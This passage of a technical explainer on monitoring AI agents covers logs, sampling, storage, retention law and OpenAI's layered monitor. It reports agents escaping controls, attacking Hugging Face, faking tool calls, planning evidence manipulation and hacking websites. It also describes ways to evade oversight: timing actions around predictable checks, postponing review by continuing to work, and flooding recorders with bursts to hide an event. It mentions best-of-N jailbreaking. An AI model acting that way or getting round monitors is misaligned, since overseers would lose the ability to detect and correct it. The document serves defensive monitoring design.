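| No upload | 2 megabytes sent to an unfamiliar address | A script sent the data, or another program on the same computer did | The operating system's record of which process opened the connection |
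| Successful upload | No connection | The agent invented the result, the data took a route that the log does not cover, or the log has a gap | The receiving server's log |
| One upload | Two uploads | The tool tried again after a delay | The tool's own log |
| Upload at 14:12 | Upload at 13:12 | The two logs use different time zones | The time settings of both recorders |

The network log is usually better evidence than the transcript of whether data left the computer, because the agent doesn't write the log. It reveals little about what the data was, since most connections are encrypted. In the first row, the engineer should treat the transfer as real and find out which program made it, even if the transcript convincingly describes ordinary repair work.

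One investigation shows why a transcript needs this kind of check. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their controls and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Kahn, 2026). The research organisations METR and Redwood Research later examined the agents' records. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained successfully faked tool calls, and major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data.

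The investigators' two main bodies of evidence were the transcripts, which included the agents' raw reasoning, and about 1.2 million file fragments from an unauthorised message board that the agents used (Hall and Thompson, 2026, *How reliably can AI audit AI?*). If a message appears in both, that is good evidence that an agent sent it, but not that the message is true, because a false claim posted by an agent would also appear in both.

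Hugging Face had only its own records at first. According to Fortune (2026), the company concluded that the attacking agent had acted entirely on its own, but its chief executive still referred to "the initiating humans" as if somebody had launched the attack deliberately. A victim's logs can show what an intruder did on its servers, but the intruder's instructions and reasoning are in somebody else's records, in this case OpenAI's.

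The record from outside the agent can also be wrong. When Snowflake compared its own early records with its AI providers' bills, it could not link nearly 50% of the spending to any individual engineer, which pointed to a large gap in its records. A similar comparison revealed a mistake in a bill, and the provider gave a refund. These are a supplier's claims in support of its product, but the method is sound and any company that pays for its AI use can try it.

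Even a single record can mix stronger and weaker evidence. Snowflake argues that a gateway's token counts are more reliable than an agent's own because the server records them. The gateway also stores the name and version of the program that sent each request, but it copies these from the request, so a program could give a false name and the gateway would record it next to an accurate token count.

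### "Nothing happened" and "nothing was recorded"

An empty log is good evidence that nothing happened only if the recorder would have captured the event. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that the billing agent sent the card file to an outside server, then finds no such connection in the network log. If the log captures 99% of connections, the chance falls to about 0.1%. If it captures only half of them, the chance is still about 5%.

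Operators can number records so that they can detect gaps. If record 1,041 is followed by record 1,045, three are missing. Numbering does not reveal that a recorder has stopped, so many recorders also send a heartbeat, a short message at regular intervals confirming they are still running. With a heartbeat every 10 seconds, the operator would normally know within about 10 seconds that the recorder had stopped or lost its connection.

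The same problem affects individual fields. Snowflake's gateway has a field for how many tokens a request reused from earlier ones, but only sometimes fills it in. Snowflake therefore tells customers to read a missing value "as unknown rather than zero". A program that treats blanks as zeros, as spreadsheets often do when summing a column, would produce a total that looks exact but is too low.

Heartbeats and sequence numbers show only that the recorder is working. If the agent can reach the internet through a second connection that the network log doesn't cover, an upload over that connection won't appear in the log, even though the heartbeats are regular and no sequence numbers are missing.

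### Faults that affect both streams

A second stream is most useful when it keeps working after the first fails. Whether it does depends on the fault as well as the streams.

| Streams | Fault that affects one | Fault that affects both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's spans and the company's firewall log | The agent's process crashes before it exports its last span | The central store that receives both runs out of space |
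| Agent's spans and the operating system's log | An update to the agent framework breaks the wrapper | The computer's disk fails before either log leaves it |
| Robot's camera and laser scanner | Mud covers the camera | The robot's main computer loses power |

Shared faults can greatly increase the number of calls that both streams miss. Suppose each of two streams misses 5% of the billing agent's 300 tool calls. If the failures are independent, both streams miss the same call 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, or less than one call per session on average. If a shared fault accounts for four of the five percentage points, both miss about 4%, or 12 calls. Each stream's own miss rate is 5% in both cases.

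An agent that wants to hide something and has administrator rights might stop every recorder on its computer at once, so odds that assume independent failures would no longer apply. The firewall log would survive if it were on a separate machine that the agent could not control.

Copied errors are harder to notice than missing records because the copies match. Cadena 3's *¿La solución para agentes de IA rebeldes?* and an article from Inc. Russia both put the number of agents in the Hugging Face incident at about 12,000, but the investigators estimated roughly 1,200. The two articles report the same interviews and examples, so they probably repeat one mistake from a common source. Two monitors that read the same incorrect transcript would likewise agree.

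### Reasoning text or network logs

Practitioners disagree about which evidence to rely on most. According to Cadena 3, Zack Korman, chief executive of the AI-monitoring company Embroidery, thinks a model's reasoning text is usually the clearest sign that something has gone wrong. Inc. Russia reports that he compares it to a malicious program announcing that it is malicious. The Hugging Face incident partly supports his view, because the agents' reasoning contained signs of deception, including plans to manipulate evidence. A network log would not contain such plans.

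The technology blogger Simon Willison prefers detailed logs of what an agent does, which engineers can examine with ordinary software. According to Cadena 3, he worries that an agent might try to deceive an AI monitor if it suspects one is watching. He also argues that OpenAI and Anthropic did not watch their agents' network activity closely enough. Avery Pennarun, chief executive of the networking company Tailscale, agrees that little of this is new to security specialists.

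Korman and Pennarun both run companies that could benefit from their advice, but the dispute also reflects a difference of profession. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* observes that AI safety researchers have largely treated the recent incidents as a failure to give models the right aims, while security practitioners have blamed missing precautions. Someone worried about a model's aims will want to read its reasoning. The essay agrees that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but rejects the idea that decades-old security methods are enough for increasingly capable agents.

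Network logs are weakest when an agent misuses a permitted connection. The same essay mentions OpenAI agents that communicated through an old wiki despite restrictions. If the operator had forbidden all outside websites, a single entry in the network log would be enough for an alarm. If the agents were allowed to browse for research, their visits might look ordinary, and an engineer would need to know what they wrote. Justin D'Souza, whose company makes Agent Beacon, told Help Net Security that conventional security tools on computers similarly miss what an agent is trying to do and how its actions fit the user's task.

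The main weakness of reasoning text, as described earlier, is that a model can leave out what influenced it. Reasoning text is also becoming harder to get. Cadena 3 reports that a new technique in a model called Astra bypasses written reasoning, and that providers withhold reasoning to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's output. According to *ИИ начали защищать от ИИ* (2026), some developers deliberately make their summaries of the reasoning less clear for the same reason. A monitor built around reasoning text could lose its main source of evidence when the provider changes a model.

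Willison's position is therefore the safer basis for a monitoring system, because an operator can keep network logs with any model and the agent doesn't write them. This is a reason to collect the logs first, but reasoning text is still worth using when it is available. If the billing agent writes that it will upload the card file and the network log contains no upload, the engineer should still cut off the agent's access, because the upload may not have started yet.

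## Data volume, storage and retention

The logs, reasoning text, activations and camera images that an operator has to store differ enormously in size. In 3 hours, the billing agent generates text that takes up less space than a typical phone photograph, while the delivery robot's cameras produce enough raw data to fill a large hard disk.

### How much data the two examples produce

The calculations below assume that a token is about 4 bytes and that the agent's requests to the model average 80,000 tokens. The model has 60 layers, and each layer computes 4,096 two-byte numbers per token. The robot's cameras take colour images of 1920×1080 pixels at 3 bytes per pixel. The figures for the robot's other sensors are also illustrative.

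| Record | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Text the agent generates | 400,000 tokens × 4 bytes | 1.6 megabytes |
| Every request in full | 200 calls × 80,000 tokens × 4 bytes | 64 megabytes |
| Activations of one layer | 400,000 tokens × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes | 3.3 gigabytes |
| Activations of all layers | 60 × 3.28 gigabytes | 197 gigabytes |
| One camera image | 1,920 × 1,080 pixels × 3 bytes | 6.2 megabytes |
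| Four cameras for a second | 4 × 30 images × 6.22 megabytes | 746 megabytes |
| Four cameras for an hour | 3,600 × 746 megabytes | 2.7 terabytes |
| Laser scanner for an hour | 3,600 × 10 sweeps × 1,000 distances × 4 bytes | 144 megabytes |
| Motion sensor for an hour | 3,600 × 200 readings × 32 bytes | 23 megabytes |

Each request repeats the conversation so far, so the full requests take up 40 times as much space as the text the agent generates. A tool result from the first hour may appear in the log dozens of times.

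Activations take up even more space, at 8,192 bytes per token for one layer, compared with 4 bytes for the token's text. The table covers only the tokens the agent generates, so recording activations for the text it reads would add more.

The robot's cameras produce more than 99.99% of its data. Discarding the motion sensor readings would save almost no storage, and those readings may be the best evidence of a bump or a fall.

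### The cost of logging

In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) discuss a bank that uses AI agents to check new clients. They argue that if the bank logged every model call, reasoning step, tool call and exchange between agents, keeping and processing the records would become impractically expensive.

Text logs are unlikely to be expensive to store. Suppose a company runs 1,000 sessions a day like the billing agent's, logs every request in full and keeps the logs for 30 days. It would hold 1.9 terabytes of logs, which would cost about $38 a month at an illustrative price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month. Keeping the activations of all 60 layers for the same period would take 5.9 petabytes (5.9 million gigabytes) and cost about $118,000 a month.

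Processing the text can cost far more than storing it. If a second model read every request in full, it would read 16 million tokens per session. At $1 per million tokens, this would cost the company $16,000 a day. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's classifiers, which check a model's outputs for violations as it runs, added 23% to the computation. Anthropic later cut this to about 1% by reserving the more compute-intensive analysis for a small share of the traffic.

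Srikumar and Nguyen advise companies to log at a suitable level of detail, leaving out some reasoning steps and tool calls. If storage is the only concern, this saves little money and loses evidence that may matter later. A company could instead store all of the text and process only part of it. But Srikumar and Nguyen also note that the records are scattered across companies that do not share them, which cheaper storage would not fix.

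### Delays near full capacity

A monitoring system also has to keep up with new events. If a program takes 10 milliseconds on average to process an event, it can handle 100 events a second. When an average of 80 arrive each second, it has spare capacity, but some events still have to wait because they arrive unevenly and the program can't use idle time to process later events in advance.

In the simplest model of a queue, the average time an event spends waiting and being processed is

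W = 1/(μ − λ)

Here μ is the service rate, the number of events the program can process per second, and λ is the arrival rate. The formula follows from two relationships. A new event has an average of L events ahead of it. Each of these takes 1/μ seconds to process on average, as does the new event, so W = (L + 1)/μ. Events arrive at a rate of λ and stay for W seconds on average, so L = λW. Substituting this into the first equation gives μW = λW + 1, and therefore W = 1/(μ − λ).

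| Events arriving per second | Average time in the system | Average number of events in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 milliseconds | 1 |
| 80 | 50 milliseconds | 4 |
| 95 | 200 milliseconds | 19 |
| 99 | 1 second | 99 |

Raising the load from 80 to 95 events a second, an increase of less than a fifth, quadruples the delay. An operator who plans to run a system at 95% of capacity should therefore expect long delays even on an ordinary day.

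The formula assumes that events arrive independently at random and that processing times follow an exponential distribution. If every event took exactly 10 milliseconds to process, the average time at 95 events a second would be 105 milliseconds instead of 200. With agents, delays may be longer than the formula predicts, because one script can produce thousands of events at once.

Above 100 events a second, the formula no longer applies because the queue keeps growing. At 120 events a second, the backlog reaches 1,200 after a minute, and a new event waits 12 seconds.

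### Blocking, buffering and dropping

Suppose the company's data folder holds 12,000 files instead of 12, and the billing agent's script opens all of them in 2 seconds. The recorder in the operating system produces 6,000 events a second. The program that stores them can handle 1,000 a second and can hold 2,000 in a buffer, a waiting area in memory.

When the buffer fills, the recorder can either block the script until there is room for the next event or drop events. The operator could also avoid the problem by providing a larger buffer in advance, in this case one that holds 10,000 events.

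| Response | Time the script takes | Events lost | Longest wait before storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the script | 10 seconds | 0 | 2 seconds |
| Use the larger buffer | 2 seconds | 0 | 10 seconds |
| Drop new events | 2 seconds | 8,000 | 2 seconds |

Blocking preserves every event, and an extra 8 seconds is probably acceptable for the billing agent. The robot's steering software can't wait for a disk, so its recorder has to buffer events or drop them. A larger buffer works only for bursts that the operator expected, and if it is in ordinary memory, a crash erases any events still in it.

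If the recorder drops new events, the record contains the first 2,400 files and then about one in six of the rest. If the card file's position in the folder is random, it has a one-in-three chance of being recorded. Dropping the oldest waiting events would keep the last 2,000 files but lose more of the earlier ones.

The overall loss rate understates the damage. If the computer otherwise produces 50 events a second, the recorder loses 1.4% of the session's roughly 552,000 events, which an engineer might consider acceptable. But it loses two-thirds of the events from the 2-second burst, the part of the session that matters most. Bursts often accompany the activity a monitor is looking for, such as mass copying, repeated failures or a program caught in a loop. An agent could also cause a burst deliberately by opening thousands of harmless files just before it opens the one it wants to hide.

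Operators can protect rare and important events, such as refused permissions and new network connections, by giving them a separate queue that file events cannot fill. The recorder should also count the events it drops, by type and time. An engineer who sees that 8,000 file events were lost at 14:12 can't tell which files were involved, but knows to check what was running then.

### Reducing the size of the records

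Operators can reduce storage costs in several ways, which differ in what they discard.

| Method | Example | What the operator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Storing repeated text once | 64 megabytes of requests become about 3 | Nothing, if the log keeps the contents and order of each request |
| Lossless compression | Text often shrinks to a third or a quarter of its size | Nothing, but searching takes more work |
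| Video compression | 2.7 terabytes an hour become about 9 gigabytes | Fine detail, especially in dark or distant parts of the image |
| Keeping only probe scores | 3.3 gigabytes of activations become 0.8 megabytes | The ability to apply a new probe to the stored data |
| Moving old records to slow storage | The size stays the same, but the price may fall by most of its original amount | Quick access |

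The figure for repeated text assumes that the agent's 300 tool results average 1,000 tokens. With the 400,000 generated tokens, this makes 700,000 tokens, or 2.8 megabytes. For each request, the log then needs a short list of the stored messages it contained. Without these lists, an engineer could find a warning that the agent received in the first hour but could not tell whether it was still in the model's context window in the third. Removing the repeats also cuts the cost of having a second model read the logs, from $16,000 a day to about $700 in the earlier example.

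Merging similar events saves more space but removes detail. For example, a single entry that reads "12,000 files opened in the data folder" omits the file names.

The video figure assumes 5 megabits a second for each camera, which makes the recording about 300 times smaller. The four cameras together produce 20 megabits a second. If the mobile connection can upload only 10 megabits a second, the robot has to store half of the video on board, about 36 gigabytes over an 8-hour day, and transfer it at the depot.

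Compressed video can also mislead an investigator, because software may miss a child in the compressed image that it detected in the original, or detect one that it originally missed. The robot should therefore store a list of the objects it detected at the time along with the video, since the list takes up little space.

Storing probe scores instead of activations saves the most space proportionally, since each score replaces 4,096 numbers. However, if only the scores are kept, a better probe developed later can't be tested on earlier sessions. A company that runs its own model may be able to recreate the activations, apart from small numerical differences, by passing the stored text through the model again. It would need the same version of the model and the exact text of each request. This takes computing time, but the text takes up less space than the activations. Customers of a model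 provider don't have this option.

Slow storage suits records that the operator will rarely need. Retrieving them can take hours, a delay that matters little for a complaint about a robot four months after the event but is a serious problem while an intruder is still active. The operator could keep 30 days of logs in fast storage and move older ones to slow storage.

### Duties to keep logs under the EU AI Act

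The EU AI Act requires some companies to keep logs for months, whereas the vehicle rules described earlier require recorders to hold only seconds or hours of data. The Act's logging duties apply to high-risk AI systems. These include certain safety components of products, as well as systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as remote biometric identification. An agent that repairs billing software would probably not count as high-risk.

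The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be designed so that they can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and must support monitoring after it goes on sale and while it is in use.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not list which events most systems must record. Remote biometric identification systems are an exception, and their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The article does not expressly require any system to log prompts, reasoning text or activations, so two companies could comply while recording very different amounts of detail.

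Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise (activeMind.legal, *Article 19*). Article 26 places a similar duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system (European Commission, *Article 26*). The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* confirms that the six-month minimum also applies to deployers.

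The words "under their control" matter when several companies run parts of one system. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging Under the EU AI Act* describes a shared obligation in which providers and deployers each keep the logs they control. A customer should therefore check before an incident which company holds the logs of tool calls and which holds the logs of the model's replies.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed all three articles to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally falls under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.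 Some older systems could therefore run for years without a duty under the Act to log anything.

The delivery robot may come under different rules because it could count as machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* removed machinery from the products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. Lawmakers wanted to avoid overlaps with the existing machinery regulation, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to that regulation by 2 August 2028, and these must reflect several of the Act's articles, including 12 and 19. Article 26 is not one of them, so the robot's manufacturer may have a clearer duty to keep logs than the company that operates it.

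The EU's AI Office can order an operator of a system it supervises to keep all data the Office considers necessary to assess compliance. The order can't restore records that the operator has already deleted.

### Privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally lets a company keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as the company's stated purpose requires. The billing agent's logs might contain customers' names and card numbers, and the robot's cameras record people walking past.

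Under Article 19 of the AI Act, the six-month minimum retention period does not protect a company if data protection law requires earlier deletion. The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that these were still under negotiation.

A company can reduce the conflict by storing events separately from their content. For example, it could keep the time, tool, filename and outcome of each call for six months, but delete the prompts and tool results after 30 days. Once those are deleted, an engineer might be unable to tell which customers' card numbers the agent had read.

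Deleting one person's data is harder when copies exist in backups and slow storage. Some companies encrypt each customer's records with a separate key and destroy the key when the data must be deleted, which makes every copy unreadable. This works poorly for a tool result that contains thousands of customers' card numbers and is encrypted with a single key. To delete one customer's data, the company would have to delete the whole result or remove that customer's lines from every copy.

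Blurring faces in a robot's video protects the privacy of passers-by and leaves most of the scene intact. But it could hide whether a pedestrian was looking at the robot before a collision, and it would prevent investigators from identifying witnesses from the video.

### Zero-retention contracts

Many businesses want their model provider to keep as little data as possible. Under a zero-retention contract, the provider does not store prompts or replies after processing a request. The provider can still check each request as it arrives, but cannot later compare it with others.

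Anthropic stopped offering such terms for its most capable models in June 2026. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and outputs from these models for 30 days because some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. Any single variation might look like an isolated mistake. If each independently has a 1% chance of success, 300 variations have a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

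Customers objected, especially in regulated industries. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published in September 2026, describes a compromise in which customers can keep the records in their own cloud storage and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search the records for signs of serious misuse, and the customer's staff review anything the systems flag. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the product entered public beta in November.

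Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* also reports that the customer receives details of the suspicious transcript, while Anthropic receives an alert but cannot access the related data. The software scans the stored data occasionally, for 15 minutes at a time. Customers pay their cloud supplier to store, read and move the records. Anthropic expects the storage fees to be "immaterial", which is plausible for text given the costs calculated above.

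OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert but not the prompt or reply, and customers can share more if they want to appeal.

Both designs make patterns across sessions easier to find without showing the text to the provider's staff, but they leave much of the investigation to the customer. If one of the customer's employees is responsible for the misuse, that employee may be able to influence what happens to the evidence, and the provider has only the alert.

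A 30-day window also limits which patterns can appear in the records. If an attacker sends one request a week for three months, no 30-day period contains more than 5 of the 13 requests. Keeping records longer would help detect this pattern, but would expose more private data if someone stole them.

OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days by default, and it can keep some data even when a customer has a zero-retention contract. Customers have to check which functions the contract covers. For example, OpenAI's service for hosting agents is not eligible and can keep data until the customer deletes it. OpenAI also keeps images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material. If an agent sends data to an outside tool server, the server's owner decides how long to keep it.

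Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a temporary exception that lets eligible customers use its Fable models without data retention while they move to the new system. Real-time classifiers still check these customers' traffic during that time, but patterns across requests are harder to detect.

Deployers of high-risk systems will need to plan for providers' retention terms before the AI Act's logging duties begin. A provider that deletes its records after 30 days, or never stores them, can't supply the logs a deployer needs five months after an incident. The deployer can avoid this by recording requests and replies at its own gateway, but it then has to pay for the storage and protect any personal data in the records.

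## Choosing how often to sample and review

A company that stores every prompt, tool call and log entry still has to decide how much of that record a monitor will review. Reviewing text usually costs far more than storing it, so many companies review only a small share. Whether a small share is enough depends on how common the failures are, how long the evidence lasts and how soon somebody has to respond.

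### Recording, keeping and examining

An operator separately chooses how often to record a stream, which records to keep, and which of those a monitor examines. Improving one of these choices does not make up for a weakness in another.

Suppose a child runs past a delivery robot and is in view of one camera for 0.3 seconds. The camera records 30 frames a second, so about nine frames show the child. After the trip, the operator keeps only one frame a second, which gives a 30% chance of keeping one of those nine. Staff then examine the images from a random 2% of trips. The chance that anyone sees the child is 0.3 × 0.02, or 0.6%.

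| Change | Chance that a reviewer sees the child |
|---|---|
| Record 60 frames a second, but still keep one | 0.6% |
| Keep every frame | 2% |
| Examine every trip | 30% |
| Keep every frame and examine every trip | 100% |

Developers can later change which records they review, but not which records they collected. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's report of that name, describes a case involving outside contractors who give feedback on Anthropic's models. From May 2025 to April 2026, the contractors' traffic ran without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the logging of their flags. Anthropic had retained transcripts, so it could run another classifier over them afterwards. Apart from deliberate tests, this classifier flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found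 no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

Anthropic later ran a larger search and found four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A company that kept only a small sample of its transcripts could not have run this search.

Later review can find a problem too late to limit the damage. Diario TI (2026) reports that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026, and that the company discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September. If Anthropic had deleted the transcript after 30 days, it might never have discovered the tip.

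### Ways to select records

Operators commonly select records in five ways, which miss different failures.

| Method | Example | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed intervals | List the agent's running programs every 10 minutes | Events that start and end between checks |
| Triggers | Review the session when the agent opens a network connection | Failures that nobody wrote a trigger for |
| Random selection | Review 5% of finished sessions | Most failures that happen only a few times |
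| Selection at the start of a trace | Decide at the first step whether to keep the trace | Failures in the traces it discards, however serious |
| Selection after the outcome is known | Keep every trace that ends in an error | Failures that look like successes |

Fixed intervals make the resources needed for monitoring easy to predict, but they make the checks predictable too. An agent that worked out the schedule could act just after one check and remove the evidence before the next. Regular checks can also line up with a repeating event, as happened with the vibration in the robot's motion record.

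A trigger can catch a brief event that a schedule would miss, but the agent may be able to influence whether the trigger fires. OpenAI's monitor for Codex, its coding agent, used to start a review when the agent handed control back to the user. METR and Redwood Research tested that version in July and August 2026. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that they found an agent could postpone review indefinitely by continuing to work. The monitor also skipped compaction events, in which an agent replaces its earlier transcript with a shorter summary. As a result, about 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July.

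Random selection does not require anyone to predict what will go wrong, but it covers only the records it draws from. In a pilot that gave outside researchers data about the use of its models, Anthropic drew about 250,000 conversations for each research partner from a fixed period in April and May 2026. The pilot excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers, so no sample, however large, could have included a problem that affected only API customers.

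In head sampling, the software that begins a task decides at the start, usually at random, whether to keep the trace. It passes this decision along with the trace identifier, so every program involved keeps either all of its spans for that trace or none. If five programs each decided independently to keep 10% of traces, only one trace in 100,000 would be complete. Head sampling needs little memory, but the decision comes before anything has gone wrong, so an operator who keeps 10% of traces permanently loses the traces of about 90% of failures.

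Tail sampling selects traces after the outcome is known, so it can keep every trace with an error and a few of the others. The monitoring system has to hold all the spans until the task ends, and the billing agent's task takes 3 hours. A span from a slow sub-agent may still arrive after the decision. The method also depends on a good test of the outcome. If the billing agent rewrote the company's tests to pass without fixing the bug, the task would appear to succeed and the system would probably discard the trace.

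The outcome can include the user's reaction. OpenAI describes using reasoning models to look for signs that the model failed to help in a conversation, even when the user did not realise anything was wrong. This method can find failures that nobody thought to list. It would be less useful for an agent that works overnight, because there may be no reaction to examine.

### The chance of examining a bad session

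Suppose a monitor reviews a random fraction p of all sessions, and k sessions are bad. Each bad session escapes review with probability 1 − p, so all of them escape with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of examining at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For this chance to reach 95%, k must be at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), where ln is the natural logarithm. If the reviewer recognises only a fraction r of the bad sessions it examines, p × r replaces p. The last column below assumes that r is 80%.

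| Review fraction | Chance of examining at least one of 10 bad sessions | Bad sessions needed for a 95% chance of examining one | Bad sessions needed for a 95% chance of recognising one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 14,978 | 18,722 |
| 0.2% | 2% | 1,497 | 1,871 |
| 5% | 40% | 59 | 74 |
| 25% | 94% | 11 | 14 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 2 |

Small samples work well for common faults. If a software update makes the billing agent skip its tests in one session out of 20, a company with 1,000 sessions a day will have about 50 bad sessions daily. Reviewers who examine 5% of all sessions have a 92% chance of seeing at least one bad session on the first day.

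Rare failures take much longer to find. If one session in 100,000 involves the theft of card numbers, the same company would need to review 5% of sessions for about 16 years to have a 95% chance of examining one. Even if it reviewed every session, it would need about 300 days, because the theft has to happen before anyone can find it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that rare failures may take long observation to detect. Users and tasks change in the meantime, which complicates comparisons between models.

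Operators can improve their odds of catching a problem in a sample by looking for the conditions that make harm possible, which are often more common than the harm. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) refers to 141,006 evaluation runs in which Anthropic's models had unintended internet access, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites. A random 0.2% of the runs would have contained about 282, enough for a reviewer to notice the internet access. If each incident was a single run, the same sample would have had a 0.6% chance of including any of them. Anthropic noticed neither the access nor the hacking until events at OpenAI prompted a retrospective review.

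The reviewer's detection rate can be far below 80%. In an incident with Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, METR found that a monitor flagged about 50% of the actions when it could not read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could. Diario TI suggests that reasoning that justifies an action can mislead the monitor. Even if it examined everything, a monitor with a 1% detection rate would need 299 bad actions to have a 95% chance of flagging at least one, while a monitor with a 50% rate would need 5. These figures assume that misses are independent, and the real numbers are probably higher because a justification that misleads a monitor once is likely to do so again.

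*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, points out that later filters can discard transcripts that a monitor has flagged, so a person may never see them. If a company monitors 5% of sessions, its monitor flags 80% of the bad ones among them and its filters pass on half of those, people see only 2% of all bad sessions. GovAI wants companies to publish the fraction of outputs they monitor and the fraction of synthetic attacks that reach human review.

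The operator must also choose whether to sample whole sessions or single calls. Suppose the billing agent copies the card file under a harmless name and uploads the copy an hour later. A monitor that selects 5% of calls independently has a 0.25% chance of selecting both calls, whereas one that selects whole sessions at the same rate has a 5% chance. Sampling single calls works better if the monitor reads each prompt in full, because the prompt often repeats the earlier conversation.

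During limited internal use at OpenAI, a model built for long tasks failed in ways that the company's earlier evaluations had not captured. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) lists monitoring of whole trajectories, meaning an agent's full sequence of steps, among the changes the company made before restoring access.

### The delay between checks

While an agent is still running, the operator also needs to know how long a problem could continue before the next check. If checks run every T minutes and a problem is equally likely to start at any time, the average wait is T/2 and the longest is T. With a check every 30 minutes, the average wait is 15 minutes, during which the billing agent makes about 25 tool calls, and the check itself takes more time.

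These figures assume that the evidence is still there when the check happens. If the evidence lasts d minutes and d is less than T, the chance that a check finds it is d/T, because it must have appeared during the d minutes before the check. For example, a temporary file that exists for 6 minutes has a 20% chance of being present at a half-hourly check.

When a check does find such a file, the file has existed for only 3 minutes on average. An operator that measured delays only for the files it found might conclude that its monitoring was very fast, even though it had missed 80% of these short-lived files.

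With a continuous log, such as the operating system's record of opened files, the interval between checks affects only how soon an event is noticed. Reading such a log every 30 minutes may therefore be better than listing the existing files every 5 minutes.

To make checks harder to predict, an operator can run one at a random moment within each 30-minute period. The average wait rises only to 7T/12, or 17.5 minutes, although the longest possible wait rises to almost an hour. The average rises because the gaps between checks become uneven, and a problem is more likely to start during a long gap than a short one. The extra delay is a small drawback if an agent might otherwise time its actions around the checks.

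### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI combines triggers, random selection and several stages of review. In a post on 29 October 2026, it described a system that uses little computation at first and more on cases that look suspicious. NDTV Profit describes the system's four layers, which OpenAI numbers from 0.

| Layer | Reviewer | Evidence | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes | Patterns in the model's internal activations | Send flagged activity and a random 5% of the rest to Layer 1 |
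| 1 | An AI model | Recent conversation, reasoning text and tool use | Send suspicious activity to Layer 2 |
| 2 | Investigating agents | Transcripts from across the agent's context windows, the purpose of the evaluation, and code run in isolation | Send sensitive workloads to Layer 3, or alert people directly |
| 3 | An automated investigation | Network logs, system records and earlier incidents | Decide whether to alert a human responder |

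OpenAI tunes the probes to catch as many problems as possible, even if this causes false alarms. According to Diario TI, the company adds the random 5% because it is still evaluating whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the company intends. If the probes miss a new kind entirely, Layer 1 has a 5% chance of examining any one case of it.

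The random sample also helps OpenAI estimate how much the probes miss. Suppose the probes leave 100,000 sessions unflagged, and the reviewer examines 5,000 of these and finds 2 bad ones. The best estimate is then that the probes missed 40 bad sessions, though the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 5 to 145. This estimate excludes bad sessions that the reviewer also missed.

Internal Codex traffic skips the probes and goes straight to Layer 1, as do frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which OpenAI trains its most capable models by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. NDTV Profit attributes the bypass to the sensitivity of the probes. Monitoring of these workloads therefore doesn't depend on the random 5%, but it does depend on when Layer 1 runs.

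For both, Layer 1 reviews the agent's activity at the end of each turn and at every compaction. Reviewing at compaction closes the gap that METR and Redwood found, but a long interval can still pass between reviews. Suppose the billing agent works in a single turn from 13:00 to 16:00 and compacts its transcript at 14:10 and 15:20. If it opens the card file at 14:12, the next review is 68 minutes later. A maximum interval of 30 minutes would bring that review forward to 14:40. OpenAI said in October that it was moving towards a 30-minute maximum.

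Layer 2 has separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for incidents that may need intervention, such as an agent escaping its isolated test environment. The alignment investigator looks for behaviour that may deserve research even if it poses no immediate danger. Both can reconstruct events from more of the history than the Layer 1 reviewer examines.

Layer 3 compares the transcripts with evidence from outside the conversation. OpenAI uses it for sensitive workloads, including evaluations, reinforcement learning and internal Codex use. For workloads without this layer, the Layer 2 security investigator can alert responders directly.

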